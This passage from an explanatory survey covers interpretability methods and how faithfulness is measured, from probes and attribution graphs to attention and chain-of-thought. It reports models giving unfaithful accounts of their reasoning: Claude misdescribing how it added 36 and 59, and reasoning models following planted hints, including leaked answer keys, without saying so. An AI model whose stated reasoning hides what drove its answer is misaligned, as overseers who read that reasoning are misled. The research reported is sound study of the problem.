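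$$p(\text{yes}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* contains one learned weight for each of them, *b* is a constant and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The researcher trains only the probe and leaves the network unchanged. If the probe does well on new texts, the layer contains information about the property.

Barez and colleagues write that probing work flourished between 2016 and 2019. Researchers searched activations for grammatical categories, the roles that words play in a sentence and sentence length, and catalogued many kinds of information there. A probe's weights can also indicate which individual neurons carry a property.

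A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. The moderation filter's sixth layer might encode the length of every comment because the network processes one word at a time, while the score depends only on the words. An engineer who reported that "the filter takes length into account" would be wrong, even if the probe identified length correctly every time. Calderon and Reichart therefore stress the importance of how researchers communicate probing results.

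A large probe may also learn to compute a property itself, from activations that contain only the information needed to derive it. Researchers can check for this by giving each word an arbitrary label and training the same probe to predict those labels. If it predicts the real property only slightly better than the arbitrary labels, we can infer little about the network from its success.

To find out whether the network uses the information in its activations, researchers have to intervene. They can remove the information or replace the activations with others, then see whether the predictions change.

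### Activation patching

Activation patching transplants activations from one run of a model into another. Take the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a language model should complete with "Austin". This is the clean prompt. A corrupted prompt replaces "Dallas" with "Oakland", so the right answer becomes "Sacramento". The researcher then works through four steps:

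1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activations at one place in the network with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the output moves back towards the clean answer.

The output measure could be the model's score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento". To compare different places in the network, researchers normalise the effect:

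$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the difference is 4.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one. Patching the sixth layer's activations at the name of the city raises the corrupted prompt's difference to 3.0. The effect is (3.0 + 1.0) / (4.0 + 1.0) = 0.8, so the patch recovers 80% of the gap between the two prompts. An effect of 0 would mean no change in the difference, and 1 would mean full recovery of the clean result.

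This result shows that the activations influence the answer, which a successful probe doesn't show. But the 80% isn't the sixth layer's share of the computation, because if two parts of the network carry the same information, patching either one might restore 80%, and the two effects would add up to more than 100%.

The result also depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. Both prompts here ask for a capital, so the parts of the network that respond to the word "capital" behave much the same in both runs. Patching them would have almost no effect, even though the answer depends on them. To find them, the researcher would have to change that word instead, for example by asking for the state's largest city.

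Researchers can combine many interventions to find a circuit, a small set of components responsible for a behaviour. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives an example from a model trained on children's stories. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigned a probability of 0.98 to "eat". The procedure ranks neurons by their effect on that probability and adds them to the circuit until it passes two tests. The circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour when every other neuron is set to zero, and the behaviour should collapse when only the circuit's neurons are set to zero. Passing both tests is good evidence that the circuit matters for this sentence, but the circuit might not produce "eat" in other sentences.

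### Attribution graphs

Patching tests one suspected place at a time, whereas an attribution graph maps a whole chain of steps from the prompt to the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues built the graph from features instead. They trained a replacement model that uses 30 million features to imitate the original model's neurons. A feature is an artificial neuron that is active on few inputs and often corresponds to something people recognise, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it". Researchers label a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it.

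For each prompt, the researchers added error nodes to the replacement model to supply whatever its features failed to reproduce. They also copied the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words. The graph shows which features were active and how strongly each influenced the others. Finally, the researchers removed minor features and connections and grouped related features by hand.

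For the Dallas prompt, the graph showed that features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". There was also a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on Claude itself. Claude named other state capitals when they suppressed the "Dallas" features, and answered "Sacramento" when they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones.

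These interventions are strong evidence that the "Texas" step is real, but weaker evidence that the graph is complete. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and wrote that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The error nodes show where the graph is missing something, but nobody can interpret them.

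Because the method copies the model's attention patterns, the graph also can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. When Claude had to give the opposite of "small" in French, a crucial interaction between "opposite" and "large" seemed to work by changing the attention patterns, so the graph doesn't show it. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their published examples are a biased sample, because they chose cases where the method had found something.

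### How Claude added 36 and 59

Attribution graphs can reveal a process that differs from the one a model describes. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. To find out what the relevant features responded to, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active.

The graph showed two main routes in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 fed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which fed into a feature for sums near 92. The other worked out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 9 fed into a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Lindsey and colleagues compare this feature to an entry in a memorised addition table. It activated a feature for sums that end in 5.

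Neither route is enough by itself, because the first gives only a rough estimate and the second gives only the last digit. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the method schools teach. To check whether the model had used a different method in this conversation, the researchers also traced how it produced the 95 here, and found the same features as before.

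Claude's description works as a justification, because anyone who follows it will get 95. One of its steps also resembles the real computation, since both use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But where the description carries a 1, the graph shows an estimate of the total. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the two differ because the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while its own way of adding develops separately during training. The case concerns one model's account of a sum it had already answered, so it doesn't show how often such accounts are wrong, or whether reasoning that a model writes before its answer is more accurate.

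Some of the same features were also active in text that did not ask for a sum. In a list of academic references, Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's first volume ends in 9, so the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active, and Claude predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead. This makes it much less likely that the feature was only a by-product of how they had phrased the sum.

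Other researchers describe addition in different terms. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, or coil. They propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating their positions on it. In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the interpretability company Goodfire reports that Llama 3.1 8B has a general-purpose addition module that works with circular representations of numbers.

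These accounts may differ because the models add differently. They may also describe similar computations in different terms. For example, the position along a helix could record a number's rough size, and the angle around it could record the last digit. A process explanation depends on the units the researcher chooses, so two correct explanations could look very different.

### How much of the computation researchers can explain

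The most direct recent attempt to account for a whole language model comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Instead of building a replacement from features, they split the model's own parameters into pieces. A layer's parameters form tables of numbers called weight matrices, and each matrix *W* becomes a sum of very simple ones:

$$W \approx \sum_c \vec{U}_c \vec{V}_c^{\top}$$

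Here *V* determines which pattern in the incoming activations a piece responds to, and *U* determines what the piece adds to the outgoing ones. Training favours pieces that matter on as few inputs as possible. It also requires that removing any combination of the pieces marked as unimportant for an input has little effect on the output. To enforce this, an algorithm searches for the removals that change the output most.

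Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, leaving out only the parts that convert words to numbers and back. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and on average 205 of them mattered for any one word or word fragment. They traced how some of these pieces work together to choose between "his" and "her" or to close a bracket. They also changed the model's predictions about emotions in a predictable way by editing its parameters by hand.

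To measure how much the pieces capture, they compared the resulting prediction error with the model's error during its original training. A score of 50% would mean that the pieces predict text as well as the model did halfway through:

| What the researchers ran | Prediction error | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| The important pieces plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
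| Only the important pieces | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8% to 12% |

The 82% shows that the pieces together come close to the original model, but running all of them doesn't explain how the model handles a particular input. The last figure is the relevant one for an explanation, because it measures the performance that remains when only the pieces marked as important are running. Those pieces clearly miss something, but the figure doesn't mean that about 90% of the computation is unexplained. A model's error falls quickly early in training and slowly later on, so a modest increase in error corresponds to a large share of the training compute.

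An earlier method recovered 10% when it replaced just one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4, so a similar score for an entire model is progress, although the comparison is rough because the two models are so different. In the removal test, the output still resembled the original model's to some degree after 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, but no longer did after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt, however, that complete resistance to such attacks would be desirable.

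Evidence from a much larger model suggests that individual neurons may be easier to understand than researchers had assumed. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons' influence therefore comes from a small share of their activations, so there is much less to explain.

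Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe them in words. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They also switched a neuron off and used its description to simulate its strong activations, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. These figures measure how well a short text can stand in for one neuron at a time, not how much of the model's computation the researchers can explain. Explaining that computation would also require an account of how the neurons work together and how attention moves information between words.

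Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It contributes "John" to the output in both cases, so its behavior is coherent even though the two triggers look unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. But they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so understanding one neuron rarely explains an answer.

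In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if this is right, someone could understand each neuron without being able to explain how the neurons work together to produce an output.

Process explanations have also depended heavily on specialists. For the Claude graphs, people had to label features, group them and decide which connections mattered. Anthropic estimated that this took a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of tens of words. The result may mean little to non-specialists, and researchers outside NLP rarely use explanations of internal components. Automation is reducing the labour. *ADAG* (2026) presents a system that groups the parts of an attribution graph and describes each group in words, and Tigges and colleagues left much of the experimental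 work to agents. Someone still has to judge whether the descriptions are right and whether they answer the question being asked.

Two leading research teams now put less emphasis on complete accounts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., December 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific problems directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully but now concentrates more on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to inspect their activations.

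## Faithfulness and plausibility as standards for explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, or how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that researchers often confuse the two. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 is plausible because it would convince most people who learned to carry the 1 at school, but it is unfaithful because the attribution graph showed a different computation.

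Both standards apply to process and outcome explanations. Claude's account describes a process, and it is unfaithful because it gets some of the steps wrong. A highlight on "You people" explains one outcome, and it is unfaithful if the moderation filter relied mainly on "ruin". An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. The newsgroup classifier examined with LIME did rely on "Posting", although nobody would accept that word as a sign of atheism.

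Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reasoned. An implausible explanation might make the judge suspicious, but a plausible but unfaithful one could affect the defendant's sentence without anyone noticing. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, cite research on predicting reoffending, college admissions and credit, which found that unfaithful explanations can hide a model's reliance on race or gender.

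Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to state whether they are measuring faithfulness or plausibility, and to keep human judgements of an explanation's quality out of tests of faithfulness. They argue that people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also rule out comparisons with human-labelled answers, because an explanation has to be faithful even when the model is wrong. They would apply the same tests to models that developers call inherently interpretable.

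### Three assumptions behind the tests

Researchers usually have no independent record of a network's reasoning to compare an explanation with. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests get around this by relying on three assumptions, which they set out without endorsing:

| Assumption | What researchers can test | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way | Whether a method explains two such models in the same way | One filter adds up word scores and another has memorised the totals |
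| Prediction: a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar | Whether an explanation survives a small change to the text | The filter removes one comment for "ruin" and a nearly identical one for "idiots" |
| Linearity: some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently | Whether erasing the important words changes the output | The filter reacts only to "people" and "ruin" together |

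Fidelity also relies on the model assumption, because it treats an imitator with the same outputs as a good account of the original model. If the assumption is false, the test can wrongly reject a method. For example, a method that correctly gave different explanations for the adding filter and the memorising filter would count as unfaithful.

The prediction assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it. One pair of similar comments with different explanations counts against a method, whereas proof would require checking a huge number of pairs. The assumption is also hard to apply to language, because a word such as "ruin" can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can.

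Researchers still run tests of this kind. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, describes two consistency tests that check whether words' importance scores stay stable when researchers change the model's configuration or the input. But stability is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a method that always highlighted the longest word in a comment would be stable across models without revealing anything about them.

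### Erasing the highlighted words

The linearity assumption has produced the most widely used measures. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human highlights, defined two of them. If *x* is the full text, *r* is the highlight and *p* is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } r)$$

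$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r \text{ alone})$$

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the model becomes less confident without the highlighted words. It also has low sufficiency, meaning that the model stays about as confident when given only those words. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident without the highlighted words.

Suppose again that only "people" and "ruin" affect the score of "You people ruin everything". The additive filter gave 0.90 with both words, 0.40 without "ruin" and 0.80 with "ruin" alone. A highlight on "ruin" therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A highlight on "people" has a comprehensiveness of 0.10 and a sufficiency of 0.50, so "ruin" correctly scores better on both measures.

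The measures are harder to read when words interact. The table adds the combination filter, which needs both words to reach 0.90, and an "either" filter, which gives 0.90 if at least one of them is present. Both give 0.30 otherwise. Each cell shows comprehensiveness and then sufficiency:

| Highlight | Additive filter | Combination filter | "Either" filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ruin" | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.00, 0.00 |
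| "people" | 0.10, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Both words | 0.60, 0.00 | 0.60, 0.00 | 0.60, 0.00 |

With the combination filter, "ruin" gets the highest possible comprehensiveness even though it does nothing by itself. With the "either" filter, its comprehensiveness is zero, although the word would be enough by itself. Researchers therefore need both measures to notice that a filter is doing something other than simple addition.

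Highlighting both words gives the best scores in every column, but so would highlighting the entire comment. To keep long highlights from automatically scoring best, DeYoung and colleagues set the length of highlights to the average length of the human highlights in each dataset. For methods that score every word, they also averaged the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

Even a perfect explanation can score differently on two models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show this in *Normalized AOPC* with models that add up contributions from four inputs. The contributions are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the other. Suppose the explanation states these numbers exactly, and researchers delete the inputs in order of importance. The total drop in the first model's output after each deletion is 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which averages 0.75.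 For the second model the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. The second score is higher only because that model relies on fewer inputs.

Real models differ even more. On one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the best achievable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be nearly perfect or poor. They propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text:

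$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

Finding the exact limits means trying every order of deletion, about 479 million for a twelve-word text, so Edin and colleagues approximate the limits for longer texts. Rescaling changed which models appeared most faithful. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared models without rescaling, and warn that those studies' conclusions may be wrong.

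### The problem of cut-up text

Erasure tests share LIME's problem with broken text such as "You people everything". The fall from 0.90 to 0.40 could mean that "ruin" was the reason for the score, or that the filter behaves erratically on broken text. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) raises this objection and argues for tests whose altered texts resemble the training data. LIME beat attention on comprehensiveness in all seven ERASER datasets, but the test may also favour LIME because both work by deleting words.

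One response is to replace the word with a blank. Many language models learned by filling in blanks, so their training at least included such text. Edin and colleagues used blanks where the model supported them. But a filter later trained to classify complete comments may never have classified one with a blank in it.

Another reply is to erase words only partly. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposes randomly removing some of the numbers that represent each word, according to the word's importance. It tests this using diagnosticity, a score that *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduced for judging the measures themselves. Diagnosticity is how often a measure rates a more faithful explanation above a less faithful one, with randomly generated importance scores serving as the unfaithful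 explanation. Partial erasure raised diagnosticity from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency, though choosing between the explanations at random would score 0.5.

The most direct solution is to train the model on the altered texts. Madsen and colleagues include this in their definition of faithfulness, which has two conditions. The first is agreement, which means that the importance scores predict the effects of a given set of changes within a stated tolerance. The second is validity, which means that the model's training covered those kinds of changes. The definition removes the ambiguity about "You people everything", but only for models trained this way. If the website retrained its filter to meet the validity condition, the test would apply to the new filter, not the one that removed the comment.

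### Measuring plausibility

Researchers usually measure the plausibility of a highlight by comparing it with the words people marked. Suppose a person marks "people ruin" and a method marks only "ruin". Everything the method marked is correct, so its precision is 1, but it found only half of the person's words, so its recall is 0.5. Token F1, which combines the two, is 0.67. DeYoung and colleagues also divide the number of shared words by the number of words marked by the person, the method or both, and count a match only if the result exceeds 0.5. Here it is exactly 0.5, so the highlight does not count as a match. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues check whether the words people marked rank near the top.

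People don't fully agree on which words to highlight. Across the ERASER datasets that DeYoung and colleagues checked, average agreement between annotators ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Overlap with human highlights is also only a proxy for plausibility, because readers may be convinced by reasons they wouldn't have marked themselves.

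Researchers can instead ask people directly. People commonly rate written explanations on qualities such as clarity, coherence, informativeness and helpfulness, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026). Ratings take time and money, so researchers often collect them for only a small sample.

Plausibility and faithfulness can favour different methods. In the ERASER comparison, attention agreed with human highlights better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but LIME always scored higher on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness. On film reviews, attention scored 0.417 for agreement with people and 0.129 for comprehensiveness, while LIME scored 0.280 and 0.187. Sun found that highlights linking pairs of phrases did best on most properties, but that there was a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with people. Frameworks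 for benchmarking explanation methods, such as *EvalxNLP* (2025), therefore report the two standards separately.

### The dispute over attention

The best-known argument about faithfulness in NLP is over attention. The models in this debate read a text in both directions and produce a vector for each word. An attention layer gives each vector a weight, and the prediction depends on the weighted average. Researchers often highlighted words according to these weights, implying that the words with the most weight were responsible for the output.

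Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this in two ways. They first compared attention with other measures of importance, such as how much the output changes when a word is removed. They reasoned that if attention were faithful, it would rank words similarly to these measures. On film reviews the correlation was only about 0.3, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Attention agreed better with such measures in a simpler model that processes each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspect the difference arises because the more complex model's numbers for each word also carry information about the words around it, so a heavy weight on "waste" may not reflect that word alone.

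Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of the model fixed and changed the attention weights. For one negative film review, the model had put much of its attention on "waste". They found different weights that emphasised "was" and left the output essentially unchanged at 0.01. Even shuffling the weights at random typically moved the output by only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible, so highlighting either is misleading. There were exceptions, such as a model that detected diabetes in hospital notes. Changing its attention did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

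Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention together with all its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one, so finding an alternative doesn't make the original false.

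"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed stricter tests of whether attention weights can explain a model's predictions. One test gave every word equal weight and retrained the model. On two news datasets, performance fell by less than one percentage point, so the models hardly needed attention and those datasets were unsuitable for testing it as an explanation. Another test gave the original attention weights to a simpler model that looks at each word without its context. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.753, compared with 0.404 when all words had equal weight and 0.699 when it learned its own weights. The original weights therefore contained useful information about which words mattered.

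Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to copy the original's predictions while using different attention, with considerable success. On film reviews, one such model performed as well as the original with clearly different weights, though the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. The new weights were usually poor guides for the simpler model, which scored 0.700 on film reviews with them and 0.905 with the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results should worry anyone who wants the single faithful explanation.

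Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace relied on the prediction assumption, because they looked for different explanations of the same decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the model assumption, because they looked for a second model that made the same predictions but had different explanations. Neither assumption is safe here. Two models that make the same predictions may reason differently, and faithful explanations should then show different attention weights. The experiments give good reason not to present attention as the cause of a prediction without further tests, but they don't prove that attention is never the cause.

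### Useful explanations that are false

An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a system highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they accept the correct outputs and reject the wrong ones.

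Suppose the moderation filter judges 80 of 100 comments correctly, and the highlights fall on random words when it is right and on punctuation when it is wrong. A moderator who accepts every decision is right 80 times, while one who reverses the decision whenever punctuation is highlighted is right all 100 times. Yet every highlight is false as an explanation, because the highlighted text had nothing to do with the filter's decisions, and the highlights work only as a disguised signal of whether to accept the output.

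The example is extreme, but Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between plausibility and correctness would help users somewhat, and they accept that such a system is useful. The moderator may be happy with it, but a writer who rephrased a comment to avoid the highlighted words would gain nothing, and an engineer would try to fix the wrong thing. Better decisions are therefore evidence that an explanation is useful, not that it is faithful.

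### Degrees of faithfulness and what people expect

An explanation is simpler than the model, so it will misdescribe the model on some inputs. If one counterexample makes a method unfaithful, researchers can reject every method. Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and ask for degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some types of comment but not others. They left defining "faithful enough" to other researchers. The tolerance in Madsen and colleagues' definition is one way to do it, but someone still has to decide how much error is acceptable for each use.

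In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even strict faithfulness may not be enough. They examine models like the beer-review system, whose highlights researchers call faithful because the predictor receives only the words that the selector marks. But the selector could use the whole text to make the decision itself and encode it in its choice of words, for example by marking words at the beginning for "positive" and at the end for "negative".

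To see whether this was possible, they trained a separate classifier to guess the model's decision from only the positions of the marks. For film reviews and the beer-review method, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions, but nothing in the design prevents it.

The selector can also mark an acceptable reason when the real one is embarrassing. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is short. The selector classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then marks "disappointed", which leads the predictor to the same answer. The predictor did receive only "disappointed", but a reader would wrongly conclude that the country played no part in the result.

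They trace these failures to a mismatch between what the model does and the intentions people attribute to it. Someone who sees a highlight may assume that the model summarised the text and then decided, or that it decided and then looked for evidence. They say an explanation has aligned faithfulness if it accurately describes how the model reached its decision and the model behaves as people would assume from seeing the explanation.

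Their proposed design makes the highlight evidence for the model's decision. The model first predicts from the full text. A selector then marks some words, and the model has to reach the same decision from those words alone. If the website removes comments that score at least 0.50, "ruin" passes this check for the additive filter, because it scores 0.80 by itself. For the combination filter, only "people" and "ruin" together pass. Because the model decides first, from the full text, the selector can't make the decision for it, and accuracy doesn't suffer. But the highlight may omit reasons. If "Iran" and "disappointed" were each enough for a negative prediction, a highlight on "disappointed" alone would pass.

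Aligned faithfulness also makes people part of the evaluation again, because researchers have to find out what users expect a highlight to mean. This is a different question from whether users find the highlight convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg reject plausibility as a goal because users want to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is right.

### Whether faithfulness measures agree

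For highlights, *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* reports that different measures give different results about which explanation methods are most faithful, which suggests that the measures do not capture a single property. Lyu and colleagues found that most researchers choose just one measure, so the results of different studies are often incompatible.

The faithfulness of written explanations is even harder to test, because they have no highlighted words to erase. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested seven faithfulness measures for such explanations by editing what models treat as fact. For example, they can make one version of a model treat Berlin as the capital of France and another treat London as the capital. Both versions should answer "No" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for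 different reasons. An explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful only to the first version, so a good measure should score it higher for that version.

None of the seven measures beat chance (0.5) for both models on all four tasks. The most reliable one, which rewords the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes, was significantly better than chance in five of eight cases. Yes-or-no measures did especially badly, partly because they often gave both explanations the same score, and ties counted as failures. When Zaman and Srivastava changed one of these to measure the size of the effect, its score on fact-checking rose from 0.008 to 0.824. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's case for degrees of faithfulness.

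The benchmark's edits don't always work. On a task about analogies, the edited models assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one in fewer than half of the pairs. Some of the poor results on that task may therefore come from the edits rather than the measures.

More recent results also show little agreement between measures. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares two measures on written explanations for commonsense questions. On average across four models, the measures gave opposite results for 48% of the explanations, about as often as two coin tosses would differ. Sun trained models to score higher on one measure of the faithfulness of step-by-step reasoning, but their scores on other measures didn't consistently improve. Sun also found that highlight methods with high faithfulness scores weren't necessarily good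 at showing which parts of a supplied text a model had used.

An auditor should therefore be wary of a report that only calls the filter's explanations "80% faithful". A specific result, such as the score falling by 0.50 when "ruin" is replaced with a blank, is more informative because the auditor can repeat the test and decide whether it is relevant to their question.

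## Written reasoning from language models as record or justification

Suppose the website replaces its moderation filter with a language model. Before deciding whether to remove the comment "You people ruin everything", the model writes: "This comment blames a whole group and makes no specific complaint. That is an attack on a group, so I should remove it." This text describes steps that end in a decision, as a process explanation would, but it may only be a justification for a decision that the model reached in some other way. Experiments from 2026 support both readings, finding that models' written reasons help others predict what the models will do but often leave out something that changed the answer.

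Calderon and Reichart sorted about 2,000 papers on NLP interpretability by method and found that nearly half of those from fields outside NLP used written explanations. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. They estimated that 244 of these papers presented it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

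### What the order of answer and reasons guarantees

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and everything it has written so far is part of the input for the next. If it writes the answer and then the reasons, the answer could have caused the written reasons but not the other way around, and the reverse holds if the reasons come first.

In predict-then-explain, the model answers "remove" and then gives its reasons. The reasons can't have caused the answer because they came after it. They could still be accurate if the model can draw on whatever produced the answer, but this order doesn't ensure that it does. Claude, for example, gave the sum of 36 and 59 and then incorrectly described how it had added them.

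Explain-then-predict systems generate reasons before predicting an answer. In the strictest version, a separate predictor receives only the reasons, not the comment, so its answer has to depend on them. As with the beer-review system's highlights, however, the model that wrote the reasons had access to the comment, and it may have given a more acceptable reason in place of its real one.

In chain of thought, a model writes its reasons before its answer, but it can still use the prompt directly when it answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes by which a prompt can affect an answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. On this account, reasoning is faithful if the information that matters to the answer passes through the text. Chain of thought makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it.

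### Planting a hint

The best-known test gives the model a reason that the researchers know about and checks whether it appears in the text:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The 498 questions covered academic subjects. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size explained little of the difference. The type of hint mattered a great deal:

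| Hint | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

These rates also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second procedure, which began by searching for telltale phrases, gave 82.6% overall. For Qwen3.5-27B, it gave 98.9%, compared with 68.3% from the language model judge.

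The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023, as Barez and colleagues recount, arranged the examples in their prompts so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail was not a sign of completeness. Young later measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but used more explicit hints and a broader criterion for acknowledgement. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that the model had improved,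 although the company serving it may also have updated it.

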